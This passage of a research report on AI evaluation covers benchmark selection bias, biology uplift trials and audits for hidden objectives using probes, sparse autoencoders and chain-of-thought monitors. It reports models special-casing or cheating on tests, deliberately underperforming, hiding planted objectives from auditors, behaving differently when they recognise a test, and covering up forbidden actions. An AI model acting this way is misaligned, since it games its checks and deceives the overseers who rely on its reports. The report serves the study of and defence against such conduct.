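| Variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | In points, if the standard error is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
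| 3 | 0.85 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 25 |

If a developer tests 27 equally good variants and publishes the best score, that score is on average two standard errors too high. The usual 95% margin of error would exclude the true level about half the time instead of one time in twenty. A rival that tested one model of the same quality would appear 20 points worse.

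*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a much larger effect, a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants in a simulation. Chance alone would produce that gain only if the standard error were about 65 points, so the simulated variants probably differed in quality as well. Choosing the better of two different models is ordinary product development, and a defender of the arena could fairly say that the winner deserves its higher score. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* also describes experiments on the real arena in which submitting several copies of the same model could still bring an advantage.

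An arena can remove the effect of chance by scoring the chosen model only on votes cast after the choice. Errors in those votes are independent of the selection, so the expected score is the model's true level. This takes time and more votes, and a company can still use private testing to learn what the arena's voters like. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) quotes the earlier paper's finding that proprietary models also appeared in more of the arena's contests, which gave their makers more data and led to overfitting to the arena. It concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive an answer is to a typical user, not how well a model performs in long tasks with real consequences. Using new votes would make the measure of persuasiveness more accurate, but it would still not measure performance in those tasks.

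### Repairs and their costs

Hiding the tests is an easy defence against cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, it cut the cheating rate almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks. Giving models read-only access to the tests restored their performance, though they could still write code that special-cased the tests.

Hidden tests also make unstated requirements harder to meet, since a model that cannot see the tests has no honest way to discover that its function must be called `get_annotation`. Tests are also hard to keep secret. Models did not see the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but the solutions were public. In METR's first study, several agents found the human solution online, and METR had to exclude those runs. Hiding tests does not make them more thorough, either. The first median function, which contains an honest mistake, would pass the charity's three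 tests whether or not its author had seen them.

Another simple fix is to let the model give up. Zhong and colleagues told models that they could end a task by asking for human help if they found an error in it. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with relatively little loss of performance on the original tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. This approach also requires someone to handle the requests for help. The researchers also had language models read the records of cheating runs, which caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks.

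None of this addresses code that passes its tests honestly but is not good enough to merge. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI coding company Cognition, checks for this directly. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain and listed what they would require of a solution. A solution scores zero if it fails any *blocker*, a requirement that a change must meet for a maintainer to accept it. The other requirements contribute to a weighted score. The grading combines tests with written criteria for matters such as style, scope and the quality of the model's own tests.

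Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) added more requirements that a careful programmer would infer without being told. For example, the instructions may describe a bug in one part of the code when a neighbouring part has the same bug, and a good solution fixes both. At launch in October, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version.

Building the benchmark mostly takes expert labour. Each task took its author more than 40 hours, so the 150 tasks in the first version took over 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. According to Lu and colleagues, the benchmark's rate of wrongly accepting bad solutions is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, though some bad solutions still pass. Developing the second version showed how hard it is to define a correct solution. In 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the change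 the project merged, and careful review often found subtle problems in the merged change.

Cognition also sells coding models, so it has an interest in how its benchmark, FrontierCode, ranks them. It built one of them, SWE-2, by training another company's model, Kimi K3, with reinforcement learning. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that SWE-2 scored 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1. On version 2.0 it scored 23.9% and fell from third to sixth of the eight models in Cognition's comparison. Kimi K3 fell by almost the same amount, from 44.2% to 17.7%. The training improved the score by about six points on both versions, so this comparison gives no sign of overfitting to the older one.

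When the stakes justify it, people can review each piece of work instead of relying on criteria written in advance. They can notice faults that nobody anticipated, such as Astra's misreading of its own failed experiment. But human review is far too slow to supply the millions of scores that training uses. METR suggests that language models might eventually judge the qualities that tests miss. In Epoch's trial, however, the models preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason for caution.

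For a task as simple as computing a median, a programmer can write a complete specification and prove that a function meets it, which makes the target checkable. Nobody has such a specification for "a good change to this project". Hidden tests, maintainers' criteria and human review are better proxies for a good change than the original tests, and review by a maintainer is probably the closest. Yet METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human changes that their projects had merged, and a reviewer who approves a change today can only predict whether it will be easy to maintain in two years.

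## Evaluations of whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology

Researchers cannot directly test whether an AI model would help an untrained person make a biological weapon, because no acceptable experiment would let anyone try. They can make that kind of check on a coding benchmark by asking a project's maintainers whether they would accept the code. Developers still need an answer about biological weapons before they release a model, and some laws now require them to assess the risk.

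These evaluations are meant to measure *uplift*, which is how much more a person can achieve with a model than without it. The most checkable measures are questions with an answer key, which a program can mark in minutes. The least checkable are experiments in which people spend weeks in a laboratory working on harmless tasks. Written plans, which experts have to grade, fall in between.

### Questions with an answer key

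Ordinary multiple-choice tests mostly measure whether a model can recall or recognise facts. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety introduced in 2025, is more demanding. It asks about laboratory methods and how to work out why an experiment has gone wrong. Virology experts helped write and review its 279 questions, 172 of which include images, and left out explicitly hazardous material.

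Experts averaged 22.1% on the test. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialties. By September 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 had scored 58%, according to Anthropic's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model).

Small differences between models' scores mean little. When Anthropic updated its software for running the test, Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. The gap between models and experts is far too large for such a change to explain. But an expert who scores 22% can still run a virology laboratory, so the test must omit much of what makes an expert capable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the test as a measure of virology knowledge, not of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

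The general issue is *construct validity*, which is how well a test measures what people say it measures. A *construct* is a quantity, such as skill in virology, that nobody can measure directly the way they can measure height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks that go back to Cronbach and Meehl's work in 1955. Tests of the same construct should give similar results (*convergent validity*), and those results should be less closely related to results from tests of other things (*discriminant validity*).

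The virology test may be a valid measure of knowledge but a poor measure of uplift. Even as a measure of knowledge, it may lack discriminant validity. METR notes that benchmark scores often appear highly correlated across subjects, so a better virology score may partly reflect a general improvement at answering hard questions.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmark articles from leading conferences to examine construct validity, or how well a benchmark's tasks reflect the ability it is meant to measure. It warns that if this link is weak and nobody notices, the results can lead to unsupported scientific claims and poorly founded policy. The review includes a checklist for benchmark designers.

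### Grading written plans

Writing a plan tests more than answering separate questions does, because the writer has to choose an approach, put the steps in order and notice what is missing. No answer key could cover every possible plan, so Anthropic asks specialists to develop scenarios with the model and rate them. The specialists rate uplift from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could provide) and feasibility from 0 to 3.

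Graders can disagree even when they use the same scale. Two chemistry experts considered Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The biology experts' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields.

These ratings concern help for experts, and novices may get less from the same model. Anthropic found that people who knew how to challenge the model's advice were more likely to catch its errors, which included guessed figures. When Anthropic's science fellows tried the exercise, the graders rated their plans only marginally feasible. The fellows also had to draw on their own expertise to ask useful questions.

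Automatic grading is faster but introduces other errors. One of Anthropic's tests measures whether a model can design DNA that would get past the screening systems of companies that make DNA to order. The grading software may reject some approaches that would work and accept some that would not. Anthropic intends to stop reporting this test because it doubts that the results meaningfully indicate whether the designs would work.

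Another exercise used a beneficial task, planning how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to do it. Two of the teams included plant disease specialists. The graders could not reliably tell the specialist teams' plans from the others, and the best team of generalists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. But all the teams had the model, so the exercise did not measure how well they would have done without it.

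### The Active Site laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial run by Active Site, a research organisation, with 153 participants over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Most were undergraduates, half came from biological subjects, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to a comparison group that used the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

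The five tasks were harmless, but together they resembled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff provided safety training and stated the goal of each task, but gave no technical instructions. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions and could attempt each task as often as they liked.

Participants knew whether they had a model, but the investigators, the statisticians and the staff who assessed the samples did not know who was in which group. Two coordinators who took no part in the assessment collected the samples under coded names. Staff mixed the two groups' samples before testing them.

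Before the trial began, the researchers registered its main outcome, which was completion of all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. In the table, the risk ratio is the success rate with models divided by the success rate without them. P is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio | P |
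|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The main result shows no benefit but is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The result in the last row would usually count as statistically significant, but it excludes the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, so chance alone no longer determines who is in each group.

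The trial was imprecise because few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Given the 6.6% rate they observed in the internet group, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate to about 12%. The trial would probably have missed an effect of that size, which would matter for security.

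Some of the other results favour the models. For 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked, more people in the model group reached the step, and that group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that models multiply success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. Together, the results fit a modest benefit better than no benefit, but they do not establish one.

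The participants' opinions were a poor guide to the results. Between the second and eighth weeks, people without models became more confident that models would have helped them, while people with models became less confident that the models were helping. This is a reason to be cautious about the crop exercise, in which most participants said they could not have managed without the model.

### Why high scores and a null result can both be correct

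Suppose a task requires both a correct method and manual skill. Novices find the correct method 50% of the time without a model and 90% of the time with one, but only 10% of each group has the manual skill. If method and skill are independent, the model raises the success rate from 5% to 9%. In a trial the size of Active Site's, that is about four successes against seven. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, so the trial could show no clear effect even if the model's knowledge were excellent.

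Experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include the relevant details, but a novice may not know which details matter, what to ask next or whether an answer is wrong. In the trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help with troubleshooting. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn manual technique more easily from a demonstration than from text.

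Participants who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. This could mean that the models had little to offer, or that participants who were struggling asked them more questions.

Many commentators attributed the null result to *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how people acquire by doing laboratory work. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study by SecureBio and the research institute RAND, shows that this was only part of the explanation. The researchers re-examined the DNA assembly task using the participants' conversations with models and their laboratory notebooks.

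Participants first chose materials from a supplied set, which they could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted a choice as correct if the right materials were among those requested. By that measure, 56 people in the model group chose correctly. Only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most of the others lacked manual skill, but many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt.

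The success rate at the bench was therefore as high as 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56). Even in this carefully designed trial, one measure was a weak proxy, because the request form was easy to check but did not show what people had decided to do. The models had often given wrong advice about this choice, which explains part of what looked like a lack of skill.

### Why the trial does not settle the question for newer models

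If manual skill were the only obstacle, better advice would make little difference and the null result might hold for years. But wrong advice is also an obstacle, and developers can remove it. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes the team found and handle badly worded questions much better. They expect that a new trial could find greater uplift. Nobody appears to have published a later randomised laboratory trial to test this.

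The need for manual skill may also be less of a barrier than it seems. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), by SecureBio scientists, argues that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so society should not rely on inexperience for protection. The trial gives this some support, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher.

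Like the upper bound after zero failures, the trial's confidence interval applies only to the conditions tested, which included mid-2025 models, four hours of training in how to use them, and a stocked laboratory. The task was easier than it would be in reality in that participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. It may have been harder in other ways, since a determined person could spend more than eight weeks or use software built around a model for laboratory work.

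Even a precise estimate of uplift would not be enough to estimate harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports what forecasters would expect if a future trial found that models made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their forecast depends on judgements about motives, materials and law enforcement as well as biology, so no laboratory experiment could check it.

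### Showing that a capability is absent

A model has a capability if there is some way of using it that succeeds. If E is the set of all the ways people might use the model, including their prompts, tools and number of attempts, the two possible claims are:

present: for some e in E, the model succeeds

absent: for every e in E, the model fails

One success proves that a model has a capability, but repeated failures don't prove that it lacks one, because an untried method might work. Testers can therefore easily underestimate what a model can do. They may write poor prompts, or fail to provide a search engine or specialist software that real users would have. They may also stop too soon. A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts has an 82% chance of failing ten times in a row.

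Safety training can hide a capability too, because a model that refuses to answer gets a low score even if it knows the answer. For many of its biology tests, Anthropic therefore uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Even this version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks. Models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this may be more common than the company believes.

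Anthropic's system card for the Claude 4 models distinguishes two uses of tests. A *rule-out* evaluation is meant to show that a model is below a danger threshold. It works if any model above the threshold could do the task, because then a model that fails despite a serious effort to help it succeed must be below the threshold. A *rule-in* evaluation is meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold. It is much harder to run and typically requires a trial with people.

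When a model passes a rule-out test, its developer loses a reason to think it is safe. Passing doesn't show that the model is dangerous, because the test checks only a minimum requirement for being dangerous. Biology benchmarks helped rule out serious uplift while models scored below experts. Models now outscore experts on most of them, so those benchmarks no longer help rule it out.

Trials cannot easily replace benchmarks because they take so much time and staff. Four people worked on the Active Site trial for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Money is less of a constraint. METR estimates that the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark, LAB-Bench. METR proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the benchmarks that developers run on every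 model are still informative.

### Decisions under doubt

Anthropic had to make such a decision in May 2025, before releasing Claude Opus 4. The company's policy set a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or make, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on proxy tasks, and some outside testers reported that it performed differently in kind from any model they had tested. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined whether the model crossed the threshold, but applied the stronger protections because it could not rule this out.

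The protections included classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow range of harmful material. They also included more than 100 security controls, mainly to prevent theft of the *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model. According to Anthropic's announcement, the policy requires stronger protections unless the company has shown that a model is far enough below a capability threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, met that condition and kept the ordinary protections.

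By 2026, this precaution had become routine. The September system card for Mythos 5.1 says it is difficult to tell with full confidence whether the model could significantly help people with basic training. Anthropic "conservatively treated" the model as if it could, as it had done with earlier models. The card adds that the company may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold when the relevant protections are already in place.

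It is now harder to judge whether models meet a higher threshold, which is being able to replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below this threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In September it concluded that Mythos 5.1 was also below the threshold, citing the model's weak original ideas and mistakes that only an expert would catch. It still restricted access to the model's abilities in sensitive biology.

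Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the same decision about the November model, Mythos 5.2, but asks what score would have changed it. In that model's expert exercise, no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Unless the company fixes a score in advance, outsiders can see scores rising but cannot check whether it has applied its threshold consistently.

Precaution also blocks legitimate work, because a classifier cannot reliably distinguish a researcher from an attacker. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, to reduce false alarms, Anthropic changed the model's safeguards in August 2026 so that they blocked about 85% fewer biology requests. They still blocked work with both beneficial and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) says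 the company now offers one model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

A developer that adopts these protections no longer has to determine whether the model is dangerous without them, but it does have to show that they work. This partly means showing that attackers have no reliable way around the classifiers, which is another absence claim. It is easier to investigate than uplift because testers can attack the real safeguards without laboratory work. Anthropic pays outsiders to look for general methods of defeating the safeguards, and by May 2025 its testing had found a few that might work, which it says it could address.

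The approach also depends on the developer keeping control of the model. A company that runs the model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds more uplift than expected. Developers cannot recall weights once they have published them, so they would need much stronger evidence before release.

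## Evidence from inside the model: hidden objectives and written reasoning

Tests of dangerous abilities measure a model's output, which can change if the model recognises the test, so researchers have looked for evidence that depends less on test behaviour. A developer can record a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text, and read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Either might help show whether a model has a *hidden objective*, a goal that shapes its behaviour but that it does not disclose when asked.

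### Audits with a planted answer

Researchers can't check whether a search for hidden objectives in an ordinary model got the right answer, because they don't know what objectives the model has. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem by planting an objective themselves. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the way training scored it, which is called *reward hacking*, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without any information about the objective. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of them found it.

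Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique in which the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model trained to conceal something in its replies may still reveal it when writing as the user.

The audit is checkable because the researchers know the planted objective and can mark each team's report right or wrong against it. A developer wants to establish that an audit would find any hidden objective a model might have, and one game with one objective is weak evidence of that. In another 2025 game, which Sheshadri and colleagues cite, auditors who could only exchange text with the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

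Games with human teams are also hard to repeat, because the players can't search again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead of human teams, and 56 models instead of one. They planted 14 behaviours across the models, including constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a habit of giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. They planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or documents that described it, then used a weaker or stronger form of training to discourage the models from disclosing it.

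The auditing agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most trials it also had one extra tool. It ended each audit with ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and another language model counted the audit as a success if any guess matched. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools.

| What the agent had | Successful audits |
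|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus continuations of many varied texts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many samples of the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus replies with many different forced openings | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus records from Petri, an automatic testing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus replies after the researchers altered activations to promote honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed no access to activations. Each used a second model to write a varied set of prompts, and the same techniques did no better than chat when the agent had to write its own. Tools that used activations helped most on the models that were trained on documents and received the weaker training against disclosure, where they raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training, no tool beat chat by more than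 2.1 percentage points.

A tool can also produce the right evidence without leading the agent to the right answer. One model wrote code that special-cased its tests when a problem was impossible. A tool that reads activations picked out patterns related to competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. The attempt to promote honesty misled the agent, because the altered models often admitted to misconduct they had not been trained to commit, and the agent spent its time investigating these false leads.

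### What a clean audit supports

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a probability π that a model has a hidden objective, and that an audit would find the objective with probability d if it exists. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability after a clean result is

π(1 − d) / (1 − πd)

If π is 10% and the audit is as good as the best tool in *AuditBench* (d = 58%), a clean result lowers the probability to about 4.5%. If d is 22%, the average success rate on the hardest models, it falls only to about 8%.

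Even these figures are optimistic for an ordinary model, because d was measured on planted behaviours and nobody can measure it for an objective that wasn't planted. Sheshadri and colleagues note that planting a behaviour through narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, so a behaviour that emerged more diffusely might be harder to find.

Repeating the audit may not help much either. Using only chat, the agent found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. If an audit always found half of the possible objectives and never found the rest, d would be 50%, and a second audit would add nothing. Treating the two audits as independent would wrongly put the chance of missing an objective at 25%.

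*AuditBench* also largely does not measure false accusations. Every model in it has a planted behaviour, so an agent that assumed there was something to find would always be right. A developer who audited an ordinary model this way would receive ten guesses and have no answer key to show which, if any, was correct.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of activations that predicts a label. To build one that detects dishonest replies, researchers collect replies that they have already labelled honest or dishonest, record the activations for each, and fit the weights that best separate the two groups. For a new reply with activations x₁ to x_k, the probe computes

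s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_kx_k + b

and converts s into a probability, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose there are only three activations, 0.5, 2 and −1, with weights 1, 2 and 0.5, and b is −3. Then s is 1, and the probe gives a 73% probability that the reply is dishonest. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer (one stage of the computation), but the arithmetic is the same.

Researchers often keep the probe simple on purpose. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) explains that a linear probe succeeds only if a flat boundary can separate the two groups of activations, and that many researchers treat this as the standard test of whether a model has encoded a piece of information. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability (the study of a model's internal computations), a more flexible probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise even when the activations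 do not contain the information.

A probe looks for something that its designers have already named. A *sparse autoencoder* looks for patterns without labels. It is a small network that re-expresses a model's activations as a much longer list of *features*, nearly all of which are zero for any given piece of text. It then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. If x is the list of activations, f the list of features and x̂ the rebuilt activations, a common version is

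f = max(0, Wx + b), x̂ = Vf + c

and training adjusts W, V, b and c to make |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …) small. The first term is the *reconstruction error*. The second penalises active features, and λ sets how heavily. A person or another model then reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and gives the feature a description, such as "government regulation of AI".

Such descriptions can direct an audit. One *AuditBench* model was sceptical about regulating AI, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 audits using chat alone, and in 8 of 16 using a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance and criticism of governments. With each of two tools that did not use activations, the agent found it in 15 of 16.

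### Why good scores may not reveal deception

Probe accuracy, reconstruction error and the share of features that are zero are easy to compute. But an overseer who wants to know whether a model is deceiving somebody may not be able to tell from a good score on any of these measures.

A probe can be accurate because it detects something correlated with the property it is meant to detect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of a probe for parts of speech that detects how common each word is. Similarly, if the dishonest replies in a training set were mostly about money, a probe for dishonesty could score well by detecting that topic. Matching the examples more closely reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* compares clean and corrupted versions of the same problem, but acknowledges that the corrupted number can still differ from the original in its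 digits, units or size.

Even if a probe detects the right property, the rest of the model may not use that information. To test this, researchers can change the activations along the direction the probe identified and observe whether the output changes as expected. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that several recent studies have done such tests. These tests provide much better evidence than the probe's accuracy alone, though they take more work.

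Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness. An autoencoder that stored a separate feature for every activation pattern in its training data could rebuild each pattern perfectly with one active feature. Its reconstruction and sparsity would be excellent, but it would explain nothing about how the model works.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted sparse autoencoders to models with random weights instead of trained ones. In many settings, the usual reconstruction scores and automatic ratings of how well the features could be explained were similar to those for trained models. A high score therefore does not show that the features reflect anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues still consider the scores useful, but recommend routinely comparing them with scores from random models.

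More demanding measures do distinguish the two. *SAEBench* (2025) compared autoencoders from a trained model with those from a random version of it on a wider set of tests. The trained model's autoencoders did significantly better on most of the tests that used labelled data, but the random model's scored higher on one that alters features and measures the effect on probes. The failure that Heap and colleagues found is limited to particular scores. Developers can choose better ones, but they would still need evidence that those scores are related to deception.

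Researchers also have difficulty using what they find inside a model to improve its behaviour. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), Basu and colleagues studied language models that had to recognise medical hazards. A probe on one model separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, meaning it would rank a random hazardous case above a random harmless one 98.2% of the time. The paper reports a gap of 53 percentage points between the probe's performance and that of the model's output. This figure is approximate because AUROC measures ranking, while the output is a decision.

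Basu and colleagues then tried four ways of using internal information to correct the errors, and none corrected more than a minority of them. One method, which adjusted named concepts inside a model, corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but turned 25 of 47 correct detections into misses. Detections therefore fell from 47 to 39, an effect indistinguishable from that of random changes. Adjusting the features of a sparse autoencoder changed no decisions, although 3,695 features had a statistically significant association with hazards.

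These results are evidence against using the methods for repair, but much weaker evidence against using them for detection, since the probe separated the cases very well. If false alarms were few enough, a hospital could send the cases the probe flags to a doctor without altering the model.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed its strategy in 2025, after publishing negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks (practical uses of their features). *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to solving particular safety problems, using experiments to measure progress. The team had lost confidence in one research programme but still expected access to a model's internals to be useful. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that Anthropic's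 work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests influenced the change.

### What internal evidence has contributed

The strongest argument for interpretability is that outputs alone are sometimes not enough to distinguish between two explanations of a model's behaviour. A model may behave well in a test because it would behave well anywhere, or because it has recognised the test. If the model does not mention the test in its output, even a careful reader may be unable to tell which.

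Anthropic faced this problem when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into ordinary language. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstructions. During the audit, the descriptions indicated that Claude had treated some situations as tests without saying so. The researchers checked their findings with other methods, including different interpretability techniques and changes to the prompts.

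Those checks were necessary because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true explanations. The descriptions became more informative during training on three models, but any single description could still be plausible and wrong. The tool also improved automatic audits of a deliberately misaligned model, and these audits could succeed without access to the model's training data.

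Probes might also expose programs that pass their tests by special-casing. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it efficiently enough to run while a model works. A reviewer could then inspect only the flagged programs. Goodfire has an interest in the result because it sells interpretability tools. The signal could also be absent in cases Goodfire didn't study.

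Internal evidence can also overturn a reassuring test result. Developers sometimes use *unlearning*, training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, and judge it by how far the model's test score falls. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models trained to forget material about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a low score would have been poor evidence that those models lacked the capability.

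Shone and Dunlap worked with individual neurons, which a model already contains, so they needed neither labels nor a separate network. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. In those audits, the researchers could compare each neuron with the same neuron in the original model, which considerably narrows the search. A developer looking for an objective that arose during the model's main training would have no clean original to compare against.

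Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved towards uses of this kind. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team once aimed mainly to understand models completely by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives priority to work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring misaligned behaviour that does not appear in a model's text and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team changed its priorities partly because AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. An investigation of a known incident is easier to check than a general search for hidden aims, because investigators can test whether a proposed cause reproduces the incident.

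This evidence does not mean that a developer should have to explain a model's internals before anyone may use it, and *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues against such a requirement. A hospital doesn't need to know how a surgeon's brain works to let her operate. It relies on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring of results and the power to withdraw her licence. The paper calls for similar arrangements for each use of an AI system, and points out that the EU AI Act already regulates high-risk systems through duties such as documentation, human oversight and monitoring after release. It cites the 53-point gap as evidence that understanding a model may not translate into action.

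Their argument works well where outsiders can check each result, as with a scan that a doctor also reads. It is weaker for hidden objectives, because examinations and monitoring rely on past behaviour to predict later behaviour. Konrad and colleagues themselves cite evidence that advanced models can often distinguish tests from real use. They accept internal evidence as one source among several and object only to making it decisive. That seems right, because a signal inside a model can give investigators a lead to confirm by other means, but a search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that the model has no hidden objective.

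### Written reasoning read by a second model

Many models write out a *chain of thought*, or intermediate reasoning, before they answer or act. Because this reasoning is in ordinary language, a second model can monitor it without access to the first model's activations. If the charity's assistant wrote that it would attach the full donor file because the printer might need it, the monitor could raise an alarm before the message went out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, calls this kind of monitoring a new and fragile opportunity for safety.

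An overseer might first ask for *faithful* reasoning, meaning text that accurately and completely describes how the model reached its answer. This standard is very demanding, because checking it would require a separate, complete account of the model's computation, and an overseer with that account would hardly need the text. Written reasoning is also unfaithful fairly often. Konrad and colleagues cite a study in which reasoning models often did not mention hints they had used.

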